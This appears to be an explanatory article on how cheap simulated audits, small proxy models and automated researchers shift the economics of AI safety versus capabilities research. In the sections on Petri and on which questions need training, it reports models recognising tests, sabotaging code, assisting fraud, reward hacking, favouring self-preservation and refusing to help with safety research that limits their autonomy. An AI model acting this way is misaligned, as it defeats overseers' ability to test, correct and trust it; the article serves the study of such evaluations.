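# How cheap simulated experiments change the economics of AI safety research

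## What simulated experiments are and what they cost

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find out whether they do. Capabilities researchers try to make the systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. Both groups work largely by experiment, changing a model or its training, giving it a task, and observing the results. Every experiment on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, uses computing time that someone has to pay for. Many of these experiments have become cheap, and researchers disagree about which field gains most. Some expect safety research to catch up, others expect capabilities research to pull further ahead, and a third group doubts that a shortage of experiments was ever what held safety research back.

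Safety research and capabilities research overlap a good deal. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. One team may test whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) can work alone for three hours as a product milestone, while another uses the same test as an early warning. Making this shared research cheaper may do little to shift the balance between safety and capabilities.

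A simulated experiment is a test in which a cheaper stand-in replaces part of the real situation, such as the user, the tools, the surroundings, or the full-size model. For instance, a second language model may play an angry customer and invent the contents of the customer's account as it goes along.

### Where the savings come from

Four things can make an experiment cheap: cheaper computing, small models used in place of large ones, simulated users and tools, and AI agents that do the researcher's work.

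Computing is the simplest of these. Language models run on specialised chips, and their use is commonly measured in hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the cost of testing, assumes a price of $2.50 an hour. Nvidia rates the chip at about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so a dollar buys at most some 3 × 10^18 operations, and real programs get a fraction of that. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that computing per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of about 1.38, which doubles what a fixed budget buys in a little over two years. This improvement is steady but slow compared with what the other three can offer.

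Frontier models are too expensive to train just to test an idea. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy, and found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Researchers therefore use small-scale proxies, which are experiments on a small model that help them predict what a large one would do. The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI suit this work. They come in eight sizes, and EleutherAI saved each one at 154 points during training so that others could study how a model changes as it learns.

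Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, costs even less. For example, fine-tuning a freely downloadable model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. An H100 that sustains 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed can do this in just under three hours, for about $7. Using a tenth of the text would cost about 73 cents.

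The cost of small experiments still adds up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including failed attempts and tests, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing power as the final training run alone. For GPT-4, that range implies a cost of $8 million to $120 million for research compute, which is the computing power used for experiments rather than for the final training run or for serving users.

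With simulated users and tools, researchers also spend less effort staging the situation. The best-known example is Petri, an open-source program. One model (the auditor) plays the user and invents the tools' replies, the model under test (the target) responds, and a third model (the judge) grades the conversation. Anthropic, the AI company that first built Petri, says testing a hypothesis this way takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, offers more than 170 ready-made scenarios of up to 30 turns each. It warns of "a non-trivial API spend" for the full set but gives no figure.

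We can make a fair estimate of what such an audit costs because almost all of the cost is the price of tokens. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written, and $0.50 per million for text that the provider has recently processed and kept in a cache. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports token counts and costs for fifteen models. Dividing each model's cost by its token count gives average prices from $0.22 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash to about $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

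*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average Petri run used 717,000 tokens. A run appears to mean one pass through eight short scenarios. The auditor used 467,000 of the tokens, about two thirds of them for rereading earlier text, which is billed cheaply. Gautam and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, but at Opus 4.7's prices a run would cost between $2.40 and $4.70, or 30 to 60 cents a scenario. The exact price depends on how many of the target's tokens were read and how many were written. At the same length, the 170 default scenarios would cost between $50 and $100. Conversations that ran to the full 30 turns would cost more, since each turn sends the whole conversation through the model again.

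The remaining cost is labour, which made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, counting research staff's pay in shares. An automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help, replaces some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), such agents work on known faults, including a model's willingness to help with harmful requests framed as role-play, and Petri audits serve as a check on the results.

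Agents can also do routine research tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, having an agent inspect a benchmark task for errors cost about 60 cents. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that one extended AI-research task cost between $3.90 on average with LongCat-2.0 and $89.90 with Opus 4.7. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 a year for a human researcher's pay, or about $165 an hour, so the most expensive agent costs roughly as much as half an hour of a researcher's time. This comparison makes the agent look cheaper than it is, because its cost covers only the tokens for a single attempt, which may fail.

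### The rising price of long tests

All of these prices are for short tests or small models. Testing leading models on long tasks has become more expensive. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes a tension between the falling cost of a given level of AI ability and the rising cost of finding out what the newest systems can do. Both trends can hold at once because evaluators keep moving on to stronger models and harder tasks.

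In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents through nine standard benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. Benchmark tasks have since grown longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, published in July 2026, gave agents up to 90 minutes per task, at an average cost of $10.80. By October, Li and colleagues had extended the limit to three hours, and the average cost had risen to $48.41.

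That last jump looks steeper than it was because the October benchmark had 31 new tasks and a different set of models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, cost $397 a task; without it the average drops to $23.50. Among models tested in both versions, GPT-5.6 Sol went from about $21 to $68 a task and MiniMax M3 from about $6 to $21, so their costs more than tripled as the time limit doubled. This is mostly because an agent rereads the growing record of its own work at every step. The first hour accounted for 18 per cent of the cost, the second for 31 per cent and the third for 51 per cent. Li and colleagues applied no discount for cached text, so an actual bill would rise less steeply. At list prices, one pass through all 77 tasks with GPT-6 Astra costs $30,581, and at least 83 per cent of each model's bill in the study went on tasks it never solved.

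Evaluators can shrink some tests and not others. Hugging Face compared several kinds:

| Test | What one pass involves | Cost of one pass | How far evaluators can shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model answers questions in 42 categories | $85 to $10,926 | 100 to 200 times |
| GAIA | One agent works through tasks that need web searches and files | $7.80 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
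| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning contests, 24 hours each | About $5,500 | Hardly at all |
| PaperBench | One agent reproduces 20 research papers, 12 hours each | About $9,500 | Hardly at all |

A question-based benchmark can be shortened because a small subset of the questions usually ranks models the same way as the full list. Agent tests are harder to shorten because each item is a long task whose result can vary between runs. If the task requires the agent to train a model, the test can't cost less than that training.

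Repeating tests to measure reliability multiplies these costs. Hugging Face cites one customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60 per cent on a single try to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Eight repeats of the 2025 leaderboard would have cost about $320,000. A researcher can therefore test how a model answers an awkward question for cents, but testing what an agent does on the second day of a job is getting more expensive.

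### Price, number and predictive validity

"Cheap experiments" can refer to three quantities: the price of an experiment, the number that researchers run, and predictive validity, which is how well a test's result forecasts the outcome in the real setting. Arguments about cheap experiments go wrong when they confuse these quantities.

The number of simulated experiments a team can run depends on more than price. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* names the model provider's cap on requests as the usual bottleneck when many audits run at once. Even so, studies already run large numbers of simulated conversations. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of methods for uncovering hidden behaviour in models, ran 106 Petri scenarios three times each, about 318 conversations per model, and passed only the 50 most worrying on to the investigating agent. Anthropic used its tool Bloom to test 16 models for four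 kinds of misbehaviour, with 100 simulated conversations for each kind and three repetitions. If each repetition covered the full set, that makes 19,200 conversations, far more than a small team would want to read.

The relation between number and validity can be put exactly. Suppose a test tries to estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Single runs scatter around the test's own average with standard deviation σ, and that average differs from the true rate by a fixed gap b, because the simulation is not quite like the world. The expected squared error after n independent runs is

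b² + σ²/n.

A budget B buys n = B/p runs at a price of p each, so the second term becomes σ²p/B. A lower price shrinks that term but doesn't change b². If b is 5 percentage points and σ is 10, the typical error is about 11 points with one run, 5.1 with a hundred, and 5 with a million.

Gautam and colleagues used their audit tool, SimpleAudit, to measure how much repeated runs stabilize a test score. A safety-trained model's score after one run differed from its score over ten runs by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. After nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this figure looks better than it should because the ten-run score draws on the same runs. They caution that a stable score does not prove that the test reflects safety in real use, which in their case was the use of language models by Norwegian public bodies.

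Researchers can spend money on making simulated experiments more valid rather than on running more of them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It addressed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. In the paper's version of Petri, the auditor drafts several candidates for each move, revises them after criticism from a copy of the target, and keeps the most realistic one. For roughly the same money, an ordinary audit could run for 235 turns, spread over several branches, instead of 30.

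To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target model one audit and one genuine conversation and asked which looked more real. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the copy picked the refined audit 28 per cent of the time and the most realistic branch of the longer audit 18 per cent. An audit indistinguishable from a genuine conversation would be picked 50 per cent of the time. The longer audits were less realistic but turned up more misbehaviour, so the better method depends on whether the goal is to find faults or to estimate how the model will act once in use. Realism is also only a proxy for how well an audit predicts that behaviour, since an audit can look genuine to a model and still cover situations that seldom arise.

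### Gaining relative to capabilities

Let s be the rate of progress in safety research and c the rate in capabilities research. Cheaper experiments help safety relative to capabilities only if they raise the ratio s/c, so faster safety research is not enough if capabilities research speeds up more. If cheaper experiments double s and triple c, the ratio falls by a third. Safety researchers then get twice as much done in a year, but each advance in capabilities arrives with a third less safety work behind it. If s rises by 10 per cent and c by 5 per cent, safety gains relative to capabilities.

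The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress matters because safety methods are most useful if they are ready before the systems that need them. This ratio is hard to measure. Capabilities research has benchmark scores and training costs as crude proxies for progress, but safety research has no agreed unit. The arguments therefore compare the fields indirectly, by how strongly each one's progress depends on the number of experiments its researchers can run and on how much they can trust the results.

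## The case that cheap experiments help safety research more

Researchers who expect cheap experiments to raise the ratio s/c first point out that safety and capabilities research use compute differently. Much safety research studies how an existing model behaves, which takes many short tests but no training run. A capabilities researcher with an idea for a better model has to train a model to test the idea. Results on small models don't always carry over to large ones, so a promising idea eventually needs a trial near full size.

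Auditing a model costs far less than training one. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a full audit of one model took 362 simulated conversations. A short conversation costs roughly 30 to 60 cents at Opus 4.7's prices, so the full audit would cost between $110 and $220. Longer conversations and extra judges might multiply that by ten, to as much as $2,200. At that price, the $40 million spent on GPT-4's final training run would pay for about 18,000 audits.

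The same researchers think safety research is limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of chips, so a tool that takes over routine work eases the more serious shortage. They also expect cheap tools to let universities, institutes and governments run tests that previously only AI companies could run.

A field that spends little on computing saves little when computing gets cheaper, so a small need for computing is not by itself a good reason to expect safety research to benefit much. The argument is stronger if cheap experiments mainly save researchers' time. Safety researchers could then use the extra time immediately, while capabilities researchers would still have to wait for large training runs to finish.

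Whether a new tool helps safety more than capabilities depends on how much of each project's time is human work and how much is waiting for computers. As an invented example, suppose a safety project is 80 per cent human work and 20 per cent waiting, and a capabilities project is 30 per cent human work and 70 per cent waiting. If new tools cut the human work to a tenth, the safety project goes 3.6 times as fast and the capabilities project 1.4 times as fast, so s/c rises by a factor of 2.6. If the waiting falls to a tenth instead, the safety project goes 1.2 times as fast and the capabilities project 2.7 times as fast, so s/c drops by more than half. On these assumptions, simulated users and automated researchers favour safety, while cheaper chips favour capabilities. The true shares are in dispute, as is how easily computing can replace labour.

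### How a Petri audit works

Petri is the best example of a tool that saves researchers' time. To test a model by hand, a researcher has to build an environment (the fake emails, documents and software tools the model will be given), run the model in it, read the transcripts and add up the results. Petri automates most of that. Anthropic used it to study whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative.

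The researcher first writes a seed instruction, a plain-language paragraph describing the situation to test. In the whistleblowing study, the target model was to work as an agent inside a fictional company, doing a routine job such as summarising documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing placed deep in the files.

The auditor model builds a simulated scenario from this paragraph. It makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), defines the tools the target may use, and sends the first message as the user. When the target asks to open a document, the auditor writes the document and returns it as the tool's output, because no real mailbox or file store exists.

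If the target refuses or says it suspects it is being tested, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. One scenario can therefore have several branches, which makes results harder to count. In an example from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the target mentions being tested, the auditor rewinds, and the target makes no such remark in the next branch. It is unclear whether that scenario should count as a case of evaluation awareness. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports the outcome on the last branch, the outcome on any branch, and the average over all branches.

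When the conversation ends, the judge model reads every branch and scores the target from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or "concerning" behavior. It cites particular messages to support each score. Meridian Labs advises users to compare scores between runs rather than rely on the absolute numbers, because judges using the same scoring guide are more consistent than accurate.

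A person then reads the transcripts that the judge ranked as most worrying, because an automated judge can flag harmless ones. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and their automated grader flagged some attempts. They reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts by hand, and every one was a false positive.

In the whistleblowing study, Anthropic's researchers varied the scene one feature at a time and ran seven models under five conditions. The models reported wrongdoing less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. GPT-5's average score fell from about 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 to under 0.05 when the researchers removed its freedom to act. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. In a hand-built environment,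 each variation would have required rewriting the files and tools.

### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with a pilot study of 14 leading models and 111 scenarios, run entirely through interfaces open to any paying customer. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, slightly below GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". It said 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about being tested complicated the comparison.

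*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025 as a companion to Petri, is designed to measure one behaviour closely. A researcher might use Petri to find that a model sometimes flatters users who hold delusions, then use Bloom to measure how often. Bloom works in four stages. One model analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios that might elicit it, a third runs those scenarios with the target model, and a judge scores the results. The same model can fill several of these roles.

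Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly in ten different ways. It distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The results also depended heavily on which model acted out the scenarios. For one planted trait, a markedly peppy manner, the measured gap between the altered and ordinary models was about one point with GPT-5 and about six with other models.

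The January 2026 version of Petri added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, including some about collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. Two auditors each ran every scenario and three judges scored every transcript, which produced 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, includes Bloom and lets users modify the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that others would see its results as neutral. Petri had ranked Anthropic's own model first, so the company had an obvious reason to want this. Meridian Labs now develops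 Petri with the UK institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Which safety questions need new training

Researchers can study what a model does, and in which situations, without training one, as the following three studies did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers in simulated jobs. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda split Anthropic's published rules for Claude into 205 testable statements and audited models against them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours in about 900 scenarios and found that a single factor explained 60 per cent of the variation, so a model that did well on one behaviour usually did well on most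 others. Self-preservation was the exception, and models that did well on the other behaviours tended to do worse on it.

Studying what causes bad behavior in models and how to fix it usually requires training them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers tested whether first training a model on made-up documents could prevent this spread, and concluded that it did not. They needed four or five reinforcement-learning runs for each condition because results can vary between runs. After training, they measured the result with Petri, using 101 of its scenarios and 8 of its dimensions, which made the measurement cheap but did not reduce the cost of training.

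*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also combines training with cheap audits. The researchers trained models in ways that might instil a bad trait, then had an auditor run 20 short audits on several of them to look for the trait outside the subject each model was trained on. They pooled the 50 most revealing prompts from each audited model and tested every model in the study on the pool. *AuditBench* required 56 models, each altered to have a hidden behaviour for auditing tools to find.

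Researchers can test many cures cheaply by fine-tuning a small model. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Testing whether a cure still works in the largest models takes computing power that few groups outside the big companies have, so at that stage safety researchers face the same problem of scale as capabilities researchers.

Even work on an existing model can take a lot of computing. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, sometimes by listing its features, the internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Researchers who looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, expected that finding all of them would take far more computing than training the model had.

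The first argument therefore holds well for finding faults but less well for fixing them. It is also limited because nobody can audit a model before it has been trained. Cheap audits can help researchers find a model's faults sooner after training, but safety methods that must be ready beforehand have to come from experiments on earlier or smaller models.

### How much researchers' time the tools save

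In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher describes work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts to see what each part does. The team had spent most of its time training toy models with different settings, studying the results and trying again. The researcher estimated that six to twelve months of improvements to tools, without better AI models, could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Agents would run the trials, and people would review a selection of the results.

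Two months later the researcher cut the estimated speed-up to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so jobs that used to finish within an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. This is one person's guess about one project, but it matters to the argument because the estimated speed-up shrank as the safety work became more like capabilities work, with longer training runs and more waiting.

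Petri also requires a lot of human work. Anthropic's researchers say they spend most of their time on scenarios thinking of behaviours and situations worth testing. They then draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite whatever the auditor misunderstood. Souly and colleagues found that the standard version often produced convenient tools and obviously fake outputs, so they studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its servers and built a closer imitation. The "minutes" of effort that Anthropic advertises are for a first test of an idea. A finding that others can rely on takes much longer.

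Part of that extra time goes into learning what a score depends on. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor different background materials and compared the judges' scores for reward hacking by the target. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on the ten-point scale. When it had transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark, another pair's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of the same rise. A paragraph of text can therefore change a result by several points, though the effect did not extend consistently to the other two behaviours. Slater and colleagues recommend careful piloting, which requires skilled human work.

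The tools mainly relieve a shortage of people to build environments and sort transcripts. But researchers who can choose a good question and recognise a misleading answer become more valuable when a team can run a thousand audits in a week.

### What outsiders can now test

The argument about outside access has the clearest evidence of actual use behind it. Slater and colleagues worked from Cambridge, University College London and two research programmes, and they list other users, including an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Souly and colleagues tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. They found no confirmed sabotage, but that version and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, especially research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. This finding is useful to a government because companies want to use these systems as research assistants.

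Smaller institutions can ask questions that an AI company would have little reason to ask. Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3 in Norwegian for a Norwegian public agency. They ran both models on local hardware because public bodies often can't send their data to a commercial provider. Which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether the agency cared more about average behaviour or the most severe failures.

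Money still limits outsiders. Gautam and colleagues tested one set of eight scenarios because their computing budget didn't cover the many sets needed to measure how much the choice of scenarios matters. Ahlqvist and colleagues had 149 suitable scenarios but used a random 50 to save money. Gautam and colleagues' smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, passed or played down 44 per cent of the serious failures that GPT-5 had identified, compared with about 10 per cent for judges with 35 billion and 122 billion, so an institution that can only afford a small judge will miss many serious failures.

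Companies also control access to their models, and cheaper computing does not change that. Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three open models. In some of their tests of harmful requests, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor. The researchers did not test it as a target because they expected high costs and more refusals. Even the UK institute could not read GPT-5's full reasoning, though it could read that of Anthropic's models. Meridian Labs warns users that providers may close accounts that send too many harmful requests.

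Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these obstacles, because researchers can run them without going through a provider. Outsiders can also retrain such a model to test a fix. They can find and publish faults in a closed model, but only the company that owns it can retrain it. Governments have begun to examine models with downloadable weights early. A joint team from the British institute and its American counterpart tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 after the company had announced that it would release the weights but before it did so (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

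## The case that cheap experiments help capabilities research more

Some researchers expect cheap experiments to help capabilities research most, partly because its results are easier to evaluate. A capabilities researcher usually gets a number, such as the share of programming tasks a model solved, and can use it to choose among hundreds of variants without looking closely at any of them. Safety experiments often produce transcripts that someone has to read and interpret. These researchers also think that part of safety research has to proceed one step at a time, however cheap experiments become. They add that a simulated task with an automatic score can train a model as well as test it.

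### Clear scores and cheap trials

Running an experiment costs money, and so does judging the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run costs $10 in both fields. A program scores each capabilities run for free, but a researcher spends about 18 minutes judging each safety run, which costs $50 at $165 an hour. A budget of $6,000 then pays for 600 capabilities experiments or 100 safety experiments. If the price of a run falls to $1, the same budget pays for 6,000 capabilities experiments but only about 118 safety experiments.

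Automated judges such as Petri's reduce the cost of judging, but they make mistakes. Suppose a team tries n ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores and the true merit of the ideas follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, the chosen idea will on average be better than a typical one by

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations, where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws. It is about 1.5 for ten ideas and 3.2 for a thousand. When ρ is 0.9, going from ten ideas to a thousand raises the real gain from 1.4 to 2.9. When ρ is 0.3, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the winning idea looks more than three times as good as it is.

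Both gains roughly double, so an unreliable score keeps safety research behind but does not put it further behind. The ratio s/c drops when people have to check the results, because their time costs the same even when computing gets cheaper.

### A forecast for ten research areas

In January 2026 one researcher tried to forecast which areas of AI research would first become ten times faster with the help of AI. The forecast is about automated researchers rather than cheap experiments in general, but it compares safety research with capabilities research. It rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means easiest to speed up.

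An area's score is a weighted average of its seven ratings. Two factors have a weight of 2.5: how clear the feedback is, and how far a shortage of labour, rather than computing, limits progress. Reliance on routine engineering rather than insight has a weight of 1.5, and short tasks have a weight of 1. The remaining factors are companies' incentive to automate the work (0.5), the risk of sabotage by a scheming model, meaning one that secretly works against its developers (0.4), and the amount of published material that AI systems could learn from (0.2). The forecaster combined personal judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

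| Area | What researchers do | Overall score | Clear feedback | Limited by labour, not computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (capabilities) | Write the software that lets a model use tools | 7.35 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Efficiency (capabilities) | Make models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Data generation (capabilities) | Produce and select training data | 6.22 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
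| Post-training (capabilities) | Improve a model after its first, largest stage of training | 6.21 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Dangerous-capability tests (safety) | Measure abilities such as hacking | 5.93 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| AI control (safety) | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 5.78 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Interpretability (safety) | Study what happens inside a model | 5.53 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Pre-training algorithms (capabilities) | Improve the first, largest stage of training | 5.37 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
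| Scalable oversight (safety) | Supervise work that people can't easily check | 4.76 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Alignment theory (safety) | Work out in theory how to give AI systems the right goals | 4.04 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster expects most capabilities areas to reach a tenfold speed-up before the safety areas do. Pre-training algorithms are the exception because testing them takes so much computing power.

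The two most heavily weighted factors, clear feedback and labour, nearly cancel out. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for clear feedback, against 3.4 for safety research, but safety research averages 8.1 for labour, against 4.5 for capabilities research. The overall lead of capabilities research shrinks from 1.24 points to 0.08 without the feedback factor and grows to 3.2 without the labour factor, in which case even pre-training algorithms score higher than every safety area.

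Dropping the labour factor roughly represents a world where computing is so cheap that it no longer limits anyone. In that world, safety research would lose its only clear advantage in the model. The real effect would be smaller, since a cheap experiment on a small model can't fully replace a large training run.

The forecaster spent about a week on the model and warned that its conclusions are sensitive to the weights, which are uncertain. If the other weights stayed the same, the weight on the labour factor would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two averages to be equal. Leaving out the risk of scheming reduces the lead of capabilities research to 0.94. The model also doesn't account for how easily researchers can divide up the work, what happens when AI automates only part of a job, or whether people would move from one area to another. A general advance in AI might also speed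 up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter little.

One critic argued that capabilities research will lose some of its clear feedback as models improve. Researchers testing whether a change helps an agent with week-long jobs may have to wait a week or find a quicker proxy. The rising cost of tests such as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* fits this prediction. The problem is smaller for pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and for efficiency work, where the model's abilities stay the same. Many safety experiments still produce useful results within minutes or hours.

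Another objection is that some safety work benefits from quantity even when the quality is mediocre. AI control researchers can use thousands of examples of an AI hiding a flaw in a program, including clumsy ones, to develop ways to catch it, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would probably be of little use. The forecaster accepted that quantity helps AI control and dangerous-capability tests, and conceded that the model describes improvements to today's language models. It would not have predicted an invention like the transformer, the network design those language models use.

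### Work that has to happen in order

Some safety research may take a long time no matter how many experiments people can run at once. One argument for this uses invented numbers. Suppose that making very advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are made up of 180 pieces that each take one person five years, and different people can work on them at the same time. The other 100 are made up of four chunks that take 25 years each, and adding people does not shorten them because each step within a chunk depends on the one before.

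Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years. Four would work on the long pieces, and the other 36 would each complete five short ones. Cheap experiments that sped up only the short pieces would not bring the finishing date forward.

Such tools could still help a smaller team. With 24 people, the 20 who worked on the short pieces would need 45 years. Tools that made them three times as fast would cut that to 15 years, but the programme would still take 25 years because the long pieces would take that long.

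Now suppose dangerous AI systems are 26 years away and the team of forty finishes in 25. If cheap experiments speed up capabilities research by about 8 per cent, those systems arrive after 24 years, a year before the team finishes. The team would still be late even if all 900 person-years of parallel work took no time. On these numbers, cheap experiments do harm unless they also shorten the long chunks.

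People who make this argument consider most observation of existing models parallel work, since many researchers can study a model at once. Petri audits would be an example. Proponents consider theoretical work serial, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals, and compare it to Einstein's development of general relativity, which took years of concentrated thought.

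A common reply is that more advanced models give safety researchers something real to study, and that talent and money will arrive as the danger gets closer. Both would help with work that can be done in parallel, but the work that has to be done in sequence would still take 25 years.

Nobody has measured how much of safety research is serial, and some of the serial work may depend on experiments. A researcher who needs each result to choose the next experiment will move faster if results arrive in an hour instead of a month. A lower price alone does not produce this gain, because a cheap experiment can still be slow. The 25-year minimum would also fall if AI systems could do the conceptual work faster than people, and it would not matter if safety does not need new theory.

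### How a test becomes a training environment

AI researchers have long used the same simulated tasks for testing and training. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in 2013, let programs play dozens of Atari video games. Researchers could use a game's score both to measure how well a program played and to train it. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and evaluated them on 50 others, though the programs still learned each game by playing it. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind used the platform to train a system that reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

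OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, gave many such tasks a common interface. At each step, the program sends an action and receives an observation, a reward, and a signal indicating whether the task has ended. Researchers could therefore try a learning method on a new task with very little more code.

Training environments for language models follow the same pattern. In TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, says an environment has the same structure as an evaluation. Both consist of a task, software through which the model acts, and a grader that produces a score. They differ only in how the developer uses the score.

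Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and start-ups that build training environments about how this works. In one kind of environment, an imitation of Airbnb, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model makes many attempts, a grader checks its answers, and the training program then adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely.

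A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of 2 per cent, eight attempts have a 15 per cent chance of including a success, 64 have a 73 per cent chance, and 128 have a 92 per cent chance. If attempts are cheaper, developers can run more of them on each task, which lets the model learn from harder tasks.

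A benchmark can become a template for training tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a bug in a real software project, and the project's own tests check the repair. Companies now train models on tasks of the same form, and one founder told Barber and Denain that newer versions add the issue trackers and other tools that programmers use at work. Prime Intellect has also offered to pay for environments based on well-known benchmarks. An employee of one start-up said requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

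Reuse can also make a test less informative, because a model may do well on familiar kinds of tasks without improving as much elsewhere. Capabilities researchers can get clear scores that are wrong. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on companies that sell training data, mentions unconfirmed reports of developers buying questions to climb leaderboards. It also says OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it checked.

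### What companies spend on environments

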